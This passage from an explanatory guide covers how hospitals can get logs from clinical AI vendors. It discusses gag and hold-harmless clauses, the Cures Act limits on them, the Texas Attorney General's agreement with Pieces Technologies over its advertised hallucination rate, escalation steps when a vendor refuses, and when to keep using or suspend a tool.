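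A contractual right to the logs can also work against the hospital. Many US courts consider a party to control any documents it has a legal right to obtain, so the hospital may have to get the vendor's logs and give them to the patient's lawyers. For that reason, some hospitals may prefer not to have this right, but without it they would lack the evidence they need to stop the fault from harming someone else.

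### Gag clauses and hold-harmless clauses

Contracts for electronic health records caused similar problems long before AI tools were common. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that freed vendors from liability even when their products contributed to harm and staff had followed the instructions. The vendors argued that they don't practise medicine, so clinicians should catch the software's errors. This argument is weakest when clinicians can't see the inputs that led to the error.

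A hold-harmless clause is an agreement between the vendor and the hospital. The patient never signed it, so it doesn't automatically prevent the patient from suing the vendor. But a court may look at the vendor's contract when deciding who was responsible for the patient's care, as the Alabama case shows.

Gag clauses restrict what a customer may say about a product. For *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in U.S.-funded software* (2015), Tahir obtained 11 contracts between health organisations and six of the biggest health record suppliers. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. A hospital bound by such a clause might hesitate to warn others about a fault or share a screenshot of it.

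The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limited this practice by barring developers of certified record software from restricting what customers say about matters such as the software's usability, its security and users' experiences. Rules issued in 2020 let developers keep some things confidential, including parts of the software that users don't see, and set conditions for sharing screenshots. These exceptions don't apply when someone reports a safety hazard to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation.

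The limits don't apply to a company that makes only an image reader or a scribe and has no certified software. They protect a hospital's right to talk about what it knows, but don't entitle it to the vendor's records. Hospitals therefore still need the contract terms on reporting and publishing described earlier.

### How often vendors refuse

There is little evidence on how often vendors refuse to hand over logs. Shah's statement that developers often hold the records comes from a lawyer who advises hospitals on this problem, and it doesn't address whether developers refuse to share them. The hospitals that complained of "proprietary walls" in California's inquiry were describing how vendors built their tools. Tahir's contracts show that vendors could restrict information, but not how often they enforced the clauses.

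Vendor refusals would be hard to count. Confidentiality terms may stop hospitals from describing a refusal, and many hospitals may never have asked for the information. Some vendors have nothing to hand over because they never logged the data. A network of hospitals could collect better evidence by recording each request, the data fields requested, the vendor's answer and how long the vendor took to respond.

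### Pieces Technologies and its accuracy claims

A regulator may be able to question a vendor's figures when hospitals can't check them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals sent Pieces their patients' data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI invented.

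The Texas Attorney General announced in a September 2024 press release that the state's investigation had found the accuracy figures Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on the products. The agreement, an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, also requires the company to define any accuracy measure it advertises, explain how it calculated the result, and tell customers about known harmful uses.

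Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and carries no financial penalty. It also said there was no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had developed its own. The agreement lasts five years, and the attorney general can end it after one.

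The press release makes stronger accusations than the agreement, and no court tested them. But the advertised rate would have been very hard to establish. If it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be reasonably confident of it, by the rule of three. They would also need to know which errors the company counted as severe. The agreement's requirement to publish the definition and the method is therefore more useful to a hospital than a fine would have been.

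### What to do when a vendor refuses

A hospital has several possible responses, which the table lists from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What the hospital does | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | Names the runs and fields it needs, sets a deadline and asks the vendor to stop deletion | The deadline passes without a usable answer |
| Contract remedy | Gives formal notice of a breach and uses its audit rights, price reductions or dispute procedure | The contract gives no right to the records, or the vendor still refuses |
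| Restricted use | Excludes patients for whom the tool may be unsafe, or has a clinician check every output | Staff can't carry out the checks, or serious errors still get through |
| Suspension | Hides the output from clinicians and returns to the previous way of working | The vendor doesn't supply the records by an agreed date |
| Regulator | Sends its evidence to an authority that can investigate the vendor | The authority can't act, or the risk remains |
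| Replacement | Moves to another tool, after agreeing on logs | |

The hospital doesn't have to take these steps in order. After a death, it may suspend the tool the same day. Legal duties to report incidents also apply from the start, so a US hospital that has ten work days to report a serious injury can't wait for the vendor to answer its letter.

The hospital should request specific records, such as the version, inputs and outputs of twelve named runs, because a vendor can more easily refuse a request for "all data on the tool." If the vendor refuses, the hospital should ask why. If the data never existed, the hospital can ask the vendor to start logging. If the upstream provider has the data, the vendor can ask the provider for them. If the vendor cites trade secrets, the two sides can agree on confidential access. The deadline for the request must fall before the records expire, which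 may mean within two weeks for an AI scribe's recordings.

The hospital should check the contract before it withholds any payment, because withholding payment without a right to do so may put the hospital in breach. If the contract doesn't mention logs, the hospital has more influence at renewal or when the vendor wants to sell it another product. Several customers asking for the same export will have more influence than one.

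Which authority to contact depends on the problem. In the US, the FDA deals with medical devices, state attorneys general can act on false claims, and the agency that certifies record software can act on illegal gag clauses. In Europe, a data protection authority can investigate a vendor that mishandles patients' data. None of them is likely to settle a dispute about one hospital's logs quickly.

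### When to keep using the tool

Switching off a useful tool can also harm patients. Suppose that in the worked example early treatment saves one in 20 of the 200 patients the tool correctly flags each year, or ten lives a year. Suspending the tool for three months would then lead to two or three more deaths. For other tools, the main harm is lost time. When one of the Mayo Clinic's imaging algorithms failed, the median turnaround more than doubled. A clinic that suspends its AI scribe has to give doctors time to write notes themselves.

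Partial evidence can justify keeping a tool if clinicians don't take the absence of an alarm as reassurance. The hospital in the example knows that the tool's sensitivity is between 27% and 55%. If nurses still check patients as often as they did before the tool, the alarms add to what they would notice anyway, even at 27%. If the ward has cut back on checks because it relies on the score, nearly three-quarters of deteriorating patients could go without a warning. The hospital should then restore the checks immediately, or suspend the tool if it can't.

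Missing records are a stronger reason to stop using an image reader that clears scans as normal without a radiologist, because nobody would see the tumours it overlooked. The hospital could have radiologists read all the scans again while it waits for the records. This would protect patients and produce reference answers for the cases the tool had cleared.

A hospital that keeps the tool needs a way to notice if it suddenly gets worse, such as counting its alarms each week and running the same test cases every Monday. The hospital should also set a date to review its decision to keep the tool. Otherwise a temporary exception can continue for years while the vendor has no reason to change.

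A hospital can keep collecting evidence about a tool after suspending it. If the vendor agrees, the tool can keep running in silent mode, where its alarms no longer influence treatment, while the hospital saves its outputs and compares them with patient outcomes.

Replacing the tool takes longest, and at first the hospital will know even less about the new tool's errors than about the old one's, unless it runs both on the same patients before switching. If the old tool is a feature of the record software, the hospital can often turn it off without replacing the whole system, and buy a tool that exchanges data through the hospital's own gateway.
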